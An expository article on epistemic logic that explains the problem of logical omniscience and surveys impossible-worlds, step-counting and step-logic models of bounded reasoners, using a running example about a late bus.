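# Modelling other agents' beliefs without logical omniscience

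## What is logical omniscience, and why does it matter when one agent models another?

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. No person or computer has it, because both have limited time and memory. Yet the standard formal model of belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists have used since the 1960s, fits only agents who do. This matters when one agent (the modeller) uses the model to work out what another agent (the target) believes, because the modeller will credit the target with conclusions the target has never drawn. A developer who trains an AI system on people's ratings runs the same risk, because a rating reflects what the rater has worked out, which may be much less than the evidence implies.

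### Belief as truth at every accessible world

The model belongs to epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Georg Henrik von Wright began its formal study in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) became its founding text. Hintikka used what logicians now call possible worlds. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, in which the laws of classical logic hold. An agent's beliefs rule out some of these worlds, and the rest are called accessible worlds.

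The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with Zoe, who wonders what is in the yard. Two sentences, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", make four possible worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears the hen clucking, and the dog never barks. Two worlds stay open to her: one with a hen and a dog, and one with a hen alone. Both contain a hen, so she takes it that there is a hen. Only one contains a dog, so she has no view about the dog. Hintikka's rule for belief puts this in general form, with φ standing for any sentence:

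> An agent believes φ if and only if φ is true at every world accessible to that agent.

The accessible worlds must include the actual world when modelling knowledge but need not when modelling belief, so the model allows false beliefs.

Omniscience follows in three lines. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the argument roughly like this:

1. An agent believes φ, so φ is true at every accessible world.
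2. ψ follows logically from φ, so ψ is true at every possible world where φ is true.
3. Therefore ψ is true at every accessible world, and the agent believes ψ.

The same argument works for several premises taken together. Logical truths need no premises. They are true at every possible world, including every accessible one, so the agent believes them all. A set of beliefs is closed under a rule if it contains everything the rule yields from its members. On this model, then, beliefs are closed under logical consequence.

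Logicians usually get the same result from two principles, writing B for "the agent believes that". The K axiom is

> B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

In words, an agent who believes that φ implies ψ, and who believes φ, also believes ψ. The rule of necessitation is

> If φ is a theorem, then Bφ is a theorem.

The necessitation rule says that the agent believes every theorem, meaning everything that logic alone can prove. It applies only to theorems, so it does not make Zoe believe there is a dog just because there is one. Suppose φ → ψ is a theorem. Necessitation gives B(φ → ψ), and the K axiom then gives Bφ → Bψ. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of each of its beliefs.

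Both principles hold whichever worlds are accessible. Making the target less certain or better informed only changes which possible worlds are accessible, so it cannot remove omniscience. The modeller has to change a more basic part of the framework. One popular proposal is to add impossible worlds, which are sets of sentences that break the laws of logic but are treated as ways things might be for some agent.

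### The forms of omniscience

Logical omniscience covers several demands, and a real target may meet some but not others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven for knowledge. The table restates four of these for belief and adds consistency, which the encyclopedia treats separately.

| Demand | In symbols | How a real person falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in all logical truths | If φ is a logical truth, Bφ | Some tautologies are too long for anyone to read |
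| Closure under logical consequence | If φ entails ψ, then Bφ → Bψ | A student accepts some axioms and has no view on a distant theorem |
| Closure under believed implication (the K axiom) | If Bφ and B(φ → ψ), then Bψ | Someone believes both premises and never puts them together |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If φ and ψ are equivalent, then Bφ ↔ Bψ | A beginner accepts "if not q, then not p" and hesitates over "not both p and not-q" |
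| No contradictory beliefs | Never B(φ ∧ ¬φ) | Someone holds two beliefs without noticing that they conflict |

Closure under logical consequence is the strongest of the first four. If it covers premises taken together, it brings the other three with it.

Consistency is a separate condition, which holds only if at least one world is accessible. If none is, every sentence is true at all the accessible worlds because there is no counterexample, so the agent believes everything. The modeller therefore has no good way to describe ordinary confusion. Suppose someone thinks a meeting is on Tuesday and also thinks it is on the 14th, when the 14th is a Wednesday. Given the calendar, no possible world fits both beliefs, so the modeller must either deny that the person holds one of them or conclude that the person believes every sentence.

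### Ann and the late bus

A small case brings out what the modeller has to decide. Ann believes three things:

- p: the bridge is closed.
- p → q: if the bridge is closed, the bus takes the long route.
- q → r: if the bus takes the long route, it will be late.

A modeller knows that Ann believes these and must predict whether she will say yes when asked if the bus will be late (r).

Under Hintikka's rule, Ann believes r as soon as she believes p, p → q and q → r, so there is nothing to predict. The sentences p, q and r can each be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds. Ann's belief in p rules out four of them, her belief in p → q rules out two more, and her belief in q → r rules out one more. In the one remaining world, p, q and r are all true.

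The real Ann must apply modus ponens (from "φ" and "if φ then ψ", infer "ψ") once to reach q and again to reach r. She is a bounded reasoner, an agent with limited time, memory or inference rules. Bjerring and Skipper measure such limits by counting steps, where one step is one application of one rule. A sentence is an n-step consequence of some premises if it can be derived from them in at most n steps, using a fixed set of rules. For Ann, q is a one-step consequence and r a two-step consequence. If n is zero, she derives nothing beyond her premises, and as n grows without limit she approaches everything her rules can prove. The choice of rules matters as much as the number of steps. Bjerring and Skipper point out that an agent whose only rule is modus tollens (from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p") can derive only "not p" from those two premises, however many steps it takes.

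The modeller could be asking about any of three things here:

- What does Ann hold now? She holds the three premises.
- What could she reach in n steps? With one step she adds q, and with two steps r.
- What does logic commit her to? It commits her to r, but also to "the bus will be late or Paris is in Peru", to every tautology, and so on without end.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have standard terms for what the target actually holds, which is explicit belief, and everything that follows from it, which is implicit belief. The computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced the second term. The n-step consequences lie between the two, as the part of Ann's implicit belief that she could make explicit with a given amount of work.

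Neither Ann's current beliefs nor their logical consequences are enough on their own to predict her answer. A modeller who considers only her current beliefs will expect her to hesitate, and will probably be wrong, because two steps of reasoning about a bus are easy. A modeller who considers only what follows from those beliefs will probably be right to expect a yes, but would also have expected a yes if the reasoning took two thousand steps.

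A yes also doesn't prove that Ann believed r all along. As Bjerring and Skipper observe, hearing the question may prompt her to draw the inference. The belief ascription "Ann believes r" can therefore be false just before the question and true just after. This difference doesn't matter for predicting her answer, but it does matter for working out whether she has already left early for the bus stop.

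### What goes wrong when a modeller confuses them

*Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes two computer agents who are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. Chess is a finite game, so the rules determine whether White has a forced win from the opening position, meaning a way to play that beats every reply. The first agent infers that the second must know whether White has one. The second reflects and agrees, and they decide that there is no reason to play. But neither could search the whole tree of possible games, which is far too large. The first agent is therefore wrong about what the second knows, and the second makes the same mistake about its own knowledge because it applies the same faulty model to itself. Kurt Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, used the same example to argue that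 possible-worlds models ignore the limits on an agent's resources.

The same error can occur with a much smaller game tree. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a weak player who makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two. Afterwards a friend could explain that the bishop goes to a certain square, the player must answer in one of two ways, and each answer allows a mating move. No step would be news to the player, who knew how bishops move. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information but failed to put it together in a form that could guide action. An opponent who reasoned from what the player's knowledge implied would have expected a better move or suspected a trap.

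The gap can be wider in mathematics. A student can know the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions from which arithmetic follows, without knowing most of the theorems. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) treats this as a fact that any account of knowledge must respect. People can miss a consequence of what they know even when the proof is a single line of algebra. Schwarz's ten-year-old daughter had not seen that a two-digit number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, until Schwarz explained why. A number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew each of these facts before the explanation.

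A modeller who ignores the gap will also misread mistakes. On Hintikka's rule, if Ann does not believe r, she must lack at least one of the premises that entail it. So when she answers "I don't know" about the bus, the modeller will conclude that she has not heard about the bridge, and may waste time telling her. A teacher who reasoned this way would take a wrong exam answer to mean that the student rejects an axiom. In both cases the evidence fits equally well with an agent who has every premise but has not yet combined them, which the possible-worlds model cannot represent.

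Some "I don't know" answers do reflect missing information. A person who has never encountered the word "dodecahedron" may be unsure whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces, although it must. Schwarz counts this as ignorance about a word. The problem cases for the standard model are those where the target understands every sentence involved.

### Why anyone would idealise in this way

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who has defended the possible-worlds picture of belief, asked in the 1990s what idealising agents as logically omniscient is for. Physicists leave out friction when it makes little difference, but this idealisation leaves out reasoning itself. Stalnaker remarked that computation makes no sense as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent. His own answer involves minds divided into compartments.

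One reply is that the model describes how an ideal reasoner would think, and that real people should try to match it. Hintikka's original defence was of this kind. *Knowledge and Belief* concedes that a person may know p and fail to see that p entails q. But Hintikka held that if an argument the person would accept leads from p to q, it would be irrational for them to hear it and still claim not to know whether q. In that sense, the statement "I know p but I do not know whether q" is indefensible, and the rules of the logic describe which statements are defensible.

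Roderick Chisholm objected that there may be nothing wrong with the statement. It can be true, and any fault lies in the person's failure to draw the conclusion. Jago also questions the phrase "an argument that the person would accept". Some entailments depend on sentences too long for anyone to take in, and others on steps that someone who follows a non-classical logic would reject. Hintikka's rules still apply in these cases, although there is no argument the person would accept. One can repair the definition by requiring only that a proof of q from p exist, whether or not the person would accept it. But then the defence amounts to saying that people ought to know what follows because it follows, which was the point in dispute.

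Others criticise the norm on different grounds. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) argues that no reading of "ideally rational" makes omniscience a defensible requirement. Paul Weirich, whom Bjerring and Skipper cite with approval, holds that people who are not logically omniscient may still meet every standard that applies to agents with their limitations. A modeller does not need to resolve this dispute, because Ann may not say yes even if she ought to believe r.

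The other reply is to treat the model as an account of implicit rather than explicit belief. This is reasonable, since Jago accepts that the assumption of logical omniscience does no harm in some applications, and computer science often abstracts from the limits of real agents. But the modeller then needs a separate account of what the target explicitly believes. One approach, awareness logic, defines explicit belief as implicit belief in a sentence that the agent is also aware of. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) develops a new and more expressive version of this logic, so the search for such an account continues.

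Hawke and colleagues doubt that a clean division of knowledge into explicit and implicit describes either kind correctly. If explicit knowledge were just a list of sentences, someone could know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. That seems impossible even for the worst reasoner, because the second fact is part of the first and takes no inference. So explicit knowledge has some logical structure.

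Their complaint about the implicit half bears more directly on prediction. Beth knows a theorem because her tutor, whom she trusts, told her so. A professor she also trusts has mistakenly told her a second theorem. After long work Beth discovers that the two are inconsistent. She suspends belief in the first theorem instead of concluding that the professor was wrong, and so loses knowledge that she had. Something similar could happen to Ann, who might conclude that the bus will be late, then look up and see it arriving on time. She cannot consistently keep all three premises and deny r, but logic does not determine which premise she will give up, so a modeller who knows only what her beliefs entail cannot tell.

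## Can impossible worlds represent a mind that has not drawn its conclusions?

Impossible worlds can easily represent someone who has not drawn a conclusion, but it is much harder to use them to represent someone who has not drawn it yet but would do so at once if asked. Ann is in this position when the modeller wonders what she will say about the bus.

### Keeping the rule and changing the worlds

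The standard model makes Ann logically omniscient because logic holds at all its worlds. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) kept his rule for belief but added logically impossible worlds that "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives".

The logician Veikko Rantala gave the first worked-out examples, which he called urn models. Hazen writes in *Possible Worlds*, a note to a logicians' mailing list, that Rantala's paper developed Hintikka's ideas about ordinary logic and that Hintikka's companion paper connected them with knowledge. In an urn model, checking a sentence about "all" or "some" objects is like drawing balls from an urn whose contents may change between draws. A contradiction that takes many draws to expose can stay hidden from someone who makes only a few.

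Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, describes someone who does not know whether a certain statement of analysis is a theorem. She treats both answers as ways things might turn out, yet one of them is mathematically impossible. A model of her beliefs therefore needs to include logically impossible worlds to cover both answers.

Bjerring and Skipper set out a general version of the framework. It has a set of possible worlds, a set of impossible worlds, a function f that picks out the worlds accessible from each world, and a function V that gives each world a set of sentences. The two kinds of world use V differently:

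| Sentence | True at a possible world w if and only if | True at an impossible world w if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic sentence φ | φ is in V(w) | φ is in V(w) |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at w | ¬φ is in V(w) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at w | φ ∧ ψ is in V(w) |
| Bφ | φ is true at every world in f(w) | Bφ is in V(w) |

At a possible world, V assigns truth values only to the atomic sentences, and the usual clauses determine the truth values of the rest. (The conditional φ → ψ is short for "not both φ and not-ψ".) At an impossible world, V is a list of the sentences that are true there, which may include both a sentence and its negation, or neither. Bjerring and Skipper define validity over possible worlds alone, so the modeller can still reason classically about a target whose accessible worlds are not classical.

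Ann's case needs only two accessible worlds:

- w₁ is possible, and p, q and r are all true there.
- w₂ is impossible, and V(w₂) = {p, p → q, q → r}.

The three premises are true at both worlds, so Ann believes them. The list for w₂ includes neither q nor r, so she believes neither. She doesn't disbelieve them either, because both are true at w₁. If she then works out that the bus will take the long route, the modeller can replace w₂ with a world whose list also includes q. Ann now believes q and still has no view on r.

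The framework can also represent a person with conflicting beliefs about the date of a meeting. An impossible world can include both beliefs and the calendar fact that makes them incompatible, without including every other proposition. The modeller can therefore attribute both beliefs to the person without resolving the conflict.

### Worlds with no constraints

Bjerring and Skipper discuss two views about which sets of sentences can count as impossible worlds, using the philosopher Francesco Berto's names for them. On the "American stance", any set will do, however blatantly inconsistent. For any two different sentences φ and ψ, some impossible world then contains φ but not ψ, and nothing prevents that world from being accessible, so this stance removes logical omniscience completely.

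Unconstrained impossible worlds remove every trace of logical ability along with logical omniscience. Ann can miss a distant theorem, but she can also believe "it is snowing and it is cold" without believing that it is snowing. Bjerring and Skipper give an example of behaviour that this leaves unexplained. Someone in fragile health sees heavy snow outside, believes that a winter jacket is necessary in heavy snow, and puts one on. The wish to stay well explains the jacket only if the person also puts the two beliefs together. With unconstrained worlds, nothing in the model makes the person more likely to wear the jacket than to go out in a T-shirt.

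Bjerring also argues, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, that if any list of sentences counts as a world, the set of worlds containing a sentence carries no more information than the sentence itself. Philosophers often use this set to represent the sentence's content because it shows logical relations: if every world that contains φ also contains ψ, then φ entails ψ. But if any list counts, some world always contains φ without ψ whenever the two sentences differ, so the set no longer shows what φ entails. A modeller could replace the worlds with a list of what Ann believes and lose nothing.

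One can reply that the space of worlds still contains well-behaved ones, and that the modeller need only select them. Bjerring accepts this but asks how to select them. Knowing that a suitable class of worlds exists does not help if nobody can say which worlds belong to it.

### Worlds that obey a weaker logic

The "Australasian stance" requires every impossible world to obey some non-classical logic, which the modeller chooses. One candidate is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. A sentence can be both true and false at a world that obeys such a logic, while other sentences behave normally.

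Impossible worlds where a sentence can be both true and false stop Ann from believing every classical consequence of her premises. Suppose p → q means "either not p, or q", and p is both true and false in some world. Because p is false there, "not p" is true, so p → q is true whether or not q is. The world can therefore contain p and p → q without containing q. If such a world is accessible to Ann, she does not believe q.

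But the world that keeps Ann from believing q is one where the bridge is both closed and not closed. Jago objects that no rational agent thinks an openly contradictory situation might be real. A student who is unsure about a theorem of analysis does not suspect that some number has contradictory properties. Ann has no such suspicion about the bridge either, and fails to believe q only because she hasn't thought about the bus.

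Bjerring and Skipper raise a different objection. If every accessible world obeys the weaker logic, then Ann believes everything her beliefs entail in that logic, however long the derivation. For example, paraconsistent logics usually let one infer φ from φ ∧ ψ. If Ann believes a conjunction nested two thousand deep, she must then also believe its innermost part, although deriving it takes two thousand steps. This puts the gaps in her beliefs in the wrong place, because she can miss a single modus ponens but not the result of that long derivation.

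Not all limited reasoners use a weaker logic. Bjerring and Skipper give the example of a computer program that generates proofs in classical logic but is not logically omniscient, because its memory and running time are finite. Calling it omniscient in some non-classical logic would misdescribe both its rules and its limits.

### Why closing worlds under easy steps fails

A more natural repair is to build easy inferences into the worlds. Bjerring and Skipper call an agent logically competent if she can infer at least the trivial consequences of what she believes, meaning those within n steps for some suitable n. If n is one, the modeller might require every impossible world to contain each one-step consequence of the sentences it contains. Ann could then no longer fail to believe q, since it follows by one modus ponens. The modeller would hope that she could still fail to believe distant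 theorems.

They do not, and a short proof that Bjerring and Skipper call the collapse result shows why. Let X be the set of sentences true at some world, and suppose X contains every one-step consequence of its members under a fixed set of rules. Suppose X also contains some premises from which the rules lead to a conclusion ψ in finitely many steps.

1. Write out the derivation as a list of sentences ending in ψ. Each sentence is either a premise or the result of applying one rule to sentences earlier in the list.
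2. The first sentence is in X. It is either a premise, or something a rule yields from no premises at all, which is a one-step consequence of anything.
3. Now take any later sentence and suppose that all the sentences before it are in X. If it is a premise, it is in X already. If it comes from earlier sentences by one rule, it is a one-step consequence of members of X, and so it is in X too.
4. Repeating step 3 down the list eventually reaches ψ. Therefore ψ is in X.

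If the rules can prove everything that classical logic can, a world closed under single steps is also closed under classical consequence, so the modelled agent is again logically omniscient.

In Ann's case the collapse takes two steps. World w₂ contains p and p → q, so the new requirement adds q to its list. The list then contains q and q → r, so the requirement also adds r. If the chain had two thousand conditionals instead of two, the same requirement would add all two thousand conclusions.

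Stopping after the first step doesn't give the modeller a set closed under modus ponens. The set {p, p → q, q → r, q} contains everything that one modus ponens yields from Ann's premises, but r is one step from its new member, q. A world's list doesn't distinguish the sentences Ann started with from those she worked out, so a rule about the list applies to all of them. Raising n doesn't help, since a set closed under five steps is also closed under one. Only n = 0 avoids the collapse, and that requires nothing of the target.

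The same proof works if X is the set of Ann's beliefs instead of the contents of a world. Anyone who believes every one-step consequence of what they believe also believes every consequence that the rules can reach. Jago therefore treats the problem as one about rational belief in general, not as a defect of one formal theory.

A modeller could exempt some of the rules, since a set closed under modus ponens alone need not contain what other rules would yield. But Jago doubts that there is a principled way to choose which rules to exempt. Modus ponens seems compulsory because of what "if" means, and inferring "A and B" from A together with B seems compulsory because of what "and" means. The standard rules for the other connectives seem compulsory for the same reason, and together all these rules form a complete system for classical logic. An engineer who knows which rules a program uses can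 leave out the rest. For Ann, who can presumably apply any of the simple rules once, the choice would be arbitrary.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

Competence might not require accessible worlds to contain every easy consequence, so long as none of them contains an easy contradiction. The philosopher David Lewis had something like this in mind when he wrote to the logician Graham Priest that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but would reject suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, though he did not understand how to distinguish the two.

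Bjerring draws it by counting steps. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule produces a contradiction, a pair of the form A and ¬A. An inconsistent set that takes longer to expose is subtly inconsistent. Length is no guide to the difference: a long string of conjunctions may be obviously false, while a short formula takes some thought. Bjerring then asks for a space of worlds that meets three conditions:

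- It contains some impossible worlds.
- It contains no partial worlds. Every world is maximal, meaning that for each sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation.
- It contains no blatantly impossible worlds.

He proves that there is no such space. The proof starts from a familiar fact about classical logic. The sentences in a set can all be true together if the set meets two conditions for all sentences A and B:

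- (i) It contains exactly one of A and ¬A.
- (ii) It contains A → B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

To see this, we can count an atomic sentence as true if it is in the set and false otherwise. The two conditions match the truth tables for "not" and "if", so every longer sentence in the set is also true.

An impossible world is inconsistent, so it must break one of these conditions. If a maximal world breaks (i), it already contains a contradiction, A and ¬A. If it breaks (ii), it may contain A → B and A but lack B. Because it is maximal, it then contains ¬B, and one application of modus ponens gives B, which contradicts ¬B. Or it may lack A → B even though it lacks A or contains B. It then contains ¬(A → B), from which Bjerring allows the agent to infer both A and ¬B in one step. At least one of these contradicts something the world already contains. In every case, the agent needs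 at most one step to show that the world is impossible.

Ann's case makes the result less surprising. A world where her premises are true and the bus is on time includes the set {p, p → q, q → r, ¬r}. Deriving a contradiction from this set takes two applications of modus ponens, so the set is subtly inconsistent. A maximal world must also include q or ¬q. If it includes q, then q and q → r yield r in one step, which contradicts ¬r. If it includes ¬q, then p and p → q yield q in one step, which contradicts ¬q. A contradiction can stay two steps away only if the world includes neither the intermediate conclusion nor its negation, and a maximal world always includes one of them.

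The details depend on Bjerring's rules, and his rule for negated conditionals is slightly unusual, but the same inconsistencies take only a few steps to expose in most standard systems. The condition that excludes partial worlds matters far more than the choice of rules. World w₂ is partial, because its list has nothing about q or r, so Bjerring's proof does not exclude it.

Partial worlds raise a version of the earlier difficulty. Bjerring imagines a world at which "A and B" is true and everything else is undecided. The world contains no contradiction, but someone who knows that "A and B" is true can easily see that A is true, so it hardly describes a situation that they could take seriously. If the modeller excludes every world that leaves a one-step consequence undecided, the collapse result applies. If the modeller keeps some of these worlds, the target may miss easy consequences. Bjerring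 does not rule out a better construction, but after examining several candidates in his doctoral thesis, *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (2010), he had concluded that successful ones are "hard, if not impossible to find".

### Jago's view: no definite gap

Jago accepts that every agent who is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what they know, which he calls an epistemic oversight. But he denies that anyone can correctly point to one. In his view, it is never a clear-cut fact (never "determinate") that a particular agent has missed a particular trivial consequence of something they clearly know.

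Jago compares the problem with the sorites paradox, a puzzle about vague words. If guests at a party help themselves to sweets, taking three is not greedy and taking a thousand is. There must be a largest number that is clearly not greedy, yet nobody can rationally say which number it is. Jago thinks a long deduction works in the same way. The agent clearly knows the premises and clearly does not know the conclusion, so there must be a step where the agent's knowledge ends. But naming that step would mean saying that a rational agent had missed something obvious.

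He makes this precise in a formal model, where an impossible world has two lists, one of sentences it represents as true and one of sentences it represents as false. A world's rank is the number of nodes in the smallest proof tree showing that the lists cannot both be right. A world with the same sentence on both lists has rank 1, and a world with no conflict has infinite rank. The modeller picks a threshold, and only worlds ranked above it count as ways things might be for the agent. A conclusion is then a trivial consequence of some premises if no world above the threshold has the premises on its true list and the conclusion on its false list.

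This definition avoids the collapse because it only rules out worlds where a trivial consequence is false. It still allows worlds where the consequence is neither true nor false. A trivial consequence of a trivial consequence also need not be trivial. A modus ponens proof has three nodes, so modus ponens becomes trivial at a threshold of three. A proof of r from Ann's premises has five nodes, counted the same way. At a threshold of three, q is therefore a trivial consequence of her premises, but r is not.

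The indeterminacy comes from letting the set of accessible worlds vary. Suppose q is false in none of Ann's accessible worlds, but neither true nor false in some of them. Jago then allows an alternative set that leaves out those impossible worlds and keeps the ones where q is true. Ann does not know q on the original set, but she does on the alternative. Something is determinate only if it holds on every alternative, so it is not determinate that Ann fails to know q. Jago proves that this happens with every trivial consequence of what an agent determinately knows, wherever the modeller sets the threshold. His account is about knowledge, but he holds that almost all of it carries over to belief.

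Bjerring and Skipper raise five objections, and the most damaging uses a very simple machine. The machine believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on up to pₖ₋₁ → pₖ. Its only rule is modus ponens, which it can apply once, so the only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. The machine isn't omniscient, so by the collapse result it must fail to believe some trivial consequence of its beliefs. That consequence must be p₂, so anyone with the machine's specification can identify what it has overlooked.

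The same machine answers "yes" at once when someone asks whether p₂ is true. Bjerring and Skipper can explain this. The machine believes p₁ and p₁ → p₂, and the question triggers the one inference it can make. Even if Jago were right that the machine's lack of belief in p₂ is indeterminate, that would not explain how it produces the answer.

Jago's paper predates this example, but a reply can be drawn from it. He proposes a test for implicit belief: a person implicitly believes a sentence if they would agree to it when asked, provided they were sincere and attentive. This covers less than everything that follows from their beliefs. People who plan for next week implicitly believe that the world will not end first, although they never consider the matter. By this test the machine believed p₂ all along, so there was no oversight.

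But the reply only moves the oversight to a later step in the chain. If the machine is asked about p₃ from its original state, it needs two applications of modus ponens and can manage only one, so it does not agree. By Jago's own test, it believes p₂ and p₂ → p₃ but not p₃, which follows from them in one step. That gap is as definite as the first. Jago could answer that his notion of a trivial consequence is normative, not psychological, so a machine that misses p₃ is not rational in his sense. This would protect the theory by excluding the agents whose limits a modeller knows best. His view is more plausible for people, since nobody can state exactly how many steps Ann will take before she stops.

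Even with people, the view makes it hard to treat answers as evidence. Suppose a modeller asks a competent target about a long series of easy consequences of their beliefs and gets a prompt "yes" to each. Each answer seems a good reason to ascribe the corresponding belief. But if the target isn't logically omniscient, there was at least one easy consequence they didn't believe before the questioning. If the questions cover every easy consequence, the modeller has good evidence for each ascription and a proof that at least one is false. Bjerring and Skipper think Jago would have to say that the evidence for some ascription disappears during the questioning, and he doesn't explain how. The puzzle is resolved if each question can prompt a new belief, as it may with Ann.

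### What a fixed set of beliefs leaves out

Impossible worlds let the modeller accurately record what Ann believes at a given moment. But a text file on the bus company's server that contains only the same three sentences can have exactly the same accessible worlds as Ann. The premises are true at every one of those worlds, but neither q nor r is. If asked whether the bus will be late, Ann says yes after a moment's thought, while a search of the file finds nothing.

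The modeller can't remove the difference by adding beliefs. Putting r on Ann's list predicts her answer but implies that she had already worked it out. Adding every easy consequence of her beliefs, then every easy consequence of those, and so on, makes her logically omniscient. Any set that stops short of this leaves out some conclusion she could easily draw, and doesn't show that she could draw it. To model a competent but limited agent, the modeller therefore also has to describe how the agent gets from one set of beliefs to the next. For this reason, Bjerring and Skipper put no constraints on their impossible worlds and represent Ann's competence by the steps of reasoning she can take.

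## How can the steps and time of another's reasoning be represented?

Ann and the text file on the bus company's server hold the same three sentences, but only Ann can reason from them. Logicians have modelled this difference by counting the inferences an agent can make, giving each belief a date, or specifying the resources each inference uses. A more detailed model yields more definite predictions about Ann, but the modeller has to know more about her to use it.

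### Counting steps

Bjerring and Skipper keep the unconstrained impossible worlds and add an operator for each number n. The sentence ⟨n⟩φ means that φ is true after some chain of up to n reasoning steps. So ⟨2⟩Br means that Ann can come to believe, in at most two steps, that the bus will be late. The modeller chooses n and the set of rules.

To define the operator precisely, Bjerring and Skipper introduce the n-radius of a world, which is the set of worlds it can become through n steps of reasoning. A possible world already contains every consequence of the sentences true there, so its n-radius contains only itself. The n-radius of an impossible world w contains every world w′ that meets three conditions:

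- w′ is impossible.
- Every sentence true at w is also true at w′.
- Every sentence true at w′ follows from the sentences true at w in at most n steps.

The modeller represents a piece of reasoning by replacing each accessible world with one member of its n-radius. The formula ⟨n⟩Bφ is true if the replacements can be chosen so that φ is true at all of them.

Ann had two accessible worlds. At w₁, which is possible, p, q and r are all true. The list for w₂, which is impossible, contains only her three premises. If her only rule is modus ponens, reasoning can change w₂ as follows:

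| Steps allowed | What Ann may add to the list for w₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Nothing, or q |
| 2 | Nothing, or q, or r, or both |

With one step, the modeller can replace w₂ with a world whose list includes q. Then q is true at both accessible worlds, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true. No world in the 1-radius of w₂ contains r, so ⟨1⟩Br is false, but ⟨2⟩Br is true. Bq and Br are still false, because Ann has not done this reasoning yet. For the text file, the modeller sets n to zero. (The last row includes a world with r but not q, which suits someone who remembers a conclusion and forgets how they reached it.)

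The main theorem is that step counts add up. Suppose an agent can come to believe p₁ in m₁ steps, p₂ in m₂ steps, and so on up to pₖ in mₖ steps. Suppose also that q follows from p₁, …, pₖ in n steps. Then

> ⟨m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + n⟩Bq

The agent can work through the chains for the premises one after another. Bjerring and Skipper assume that extra sentences never block an inference, so no chain interferes with a later one. Once the agent has derived all the premises, it can reach q in n more steps.

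In their example, an agent can believe p after one step and p → q after two. One use of modus ponens then gives q, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. Ann's neighbour, for instance, might take one step to infer from a road sign that the bridge is closed, two to work out from a map that a closed bridge means taking the long route, and one to combine these conclusions.

The sum is an upper limit on the number of steps needed. Ann can reach q in one step and r in two, and she can then infer "q and r" in one more, so the theorem gives a limit of four. She needs only three, because she reaches q on her way to r.

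If the agent already believes all the premises, every m is zero. With modus ponens among the rules, the theorem then gives a replacement for the K axiom:

> Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ) → ⟨1⟩Bψ

An agent who believes both premises can come to believe the conclusion in one step, but need not believe it yet. This avoids the collapse result because each further inference adds to the step count. A conclusion that takes two thousand uses of modus ponens gets ⟨2000⟩, and 2000 is larger than any reasonable n for Ann.

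⟨n⟩Br is true if even one chain of reasoning leads Ann to r, so it describes only what she can infer. Bjerring and Skipper also define an operator [n] for what holds after every chain of up to n steps, but [n]Br is true only if Ann already believes r, because one of the permitted chains adds nothing to her beliefs. Neither operator expresses that she will reach r if left to herself.

*Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen 2015), an earlier paper by the same Mattias Skipper, gives an example of the gap. Mary sees that it is raining and knows that if it is raining, she should wear a rain jacket. She could conclude that she should wear one with a single use of modus ponens. But she could also apply modus ponens to many other things she knows, so she might use her one step on something else. A question about the jacket would direct her to the right inference. So ⟨n⟩Bφ is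 a better guide to what people will answer when asked than to what they will do unprompted.

### Giving beliefs a date

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, object that most logics treat an agent's conclusions as if they were collected in a "final tray", with no record of when the agent reached each one. Their alternative is step logic, which its developers later renamed active logic. The agent has a clock that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, the agent applies its rules to the beliefs it held one step earlier and adds anything it has just observed. It keeps an old belief only if a rule carries that belief forward.

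If Ann keeps all her beliefs and uses modus ponens, her history is short:

| Time | Ann's beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, p → q, q → r |
| 2 | The same, and q |
| 3 | The same, and r |

This is a prediction of what Ann will believe and when. It is possible only because a step-logic agent draws every conclusion its rules allow at each time step, so the prediction doesn't depend on which inference the agent chooses. A time step can therefore include many of the single inferences that Bjerring and Skipper count.

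The assumption is absurd for some rules. Suppose Ann could also infer "A and B" from any A and B, even when they are the same sentence. Using that rule alone, her three beliefs would become 12 after one time step, 147 after two and 21,612 after three. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis want the number of conclusions at each time step to be finite and preferably small, so the modeller has to choose the rules carefully.

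An earlier computer program by members of the same group limits the number in a more lifelike way. *Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes the program, which applies modus ponens only to beliefs in a small short-term store. New beliefs push out the oldest, and a belief in long-term memory enters the store only when something already there triggers it. A store of eight beliefs was the smallest that worked well across several kinds of task, and larger stores did no better. If Ann had such a memory, her conclusion about the bus would depend on her associations. She might reach q and stop, because thinking of the long route did not remind her that it takes longer.

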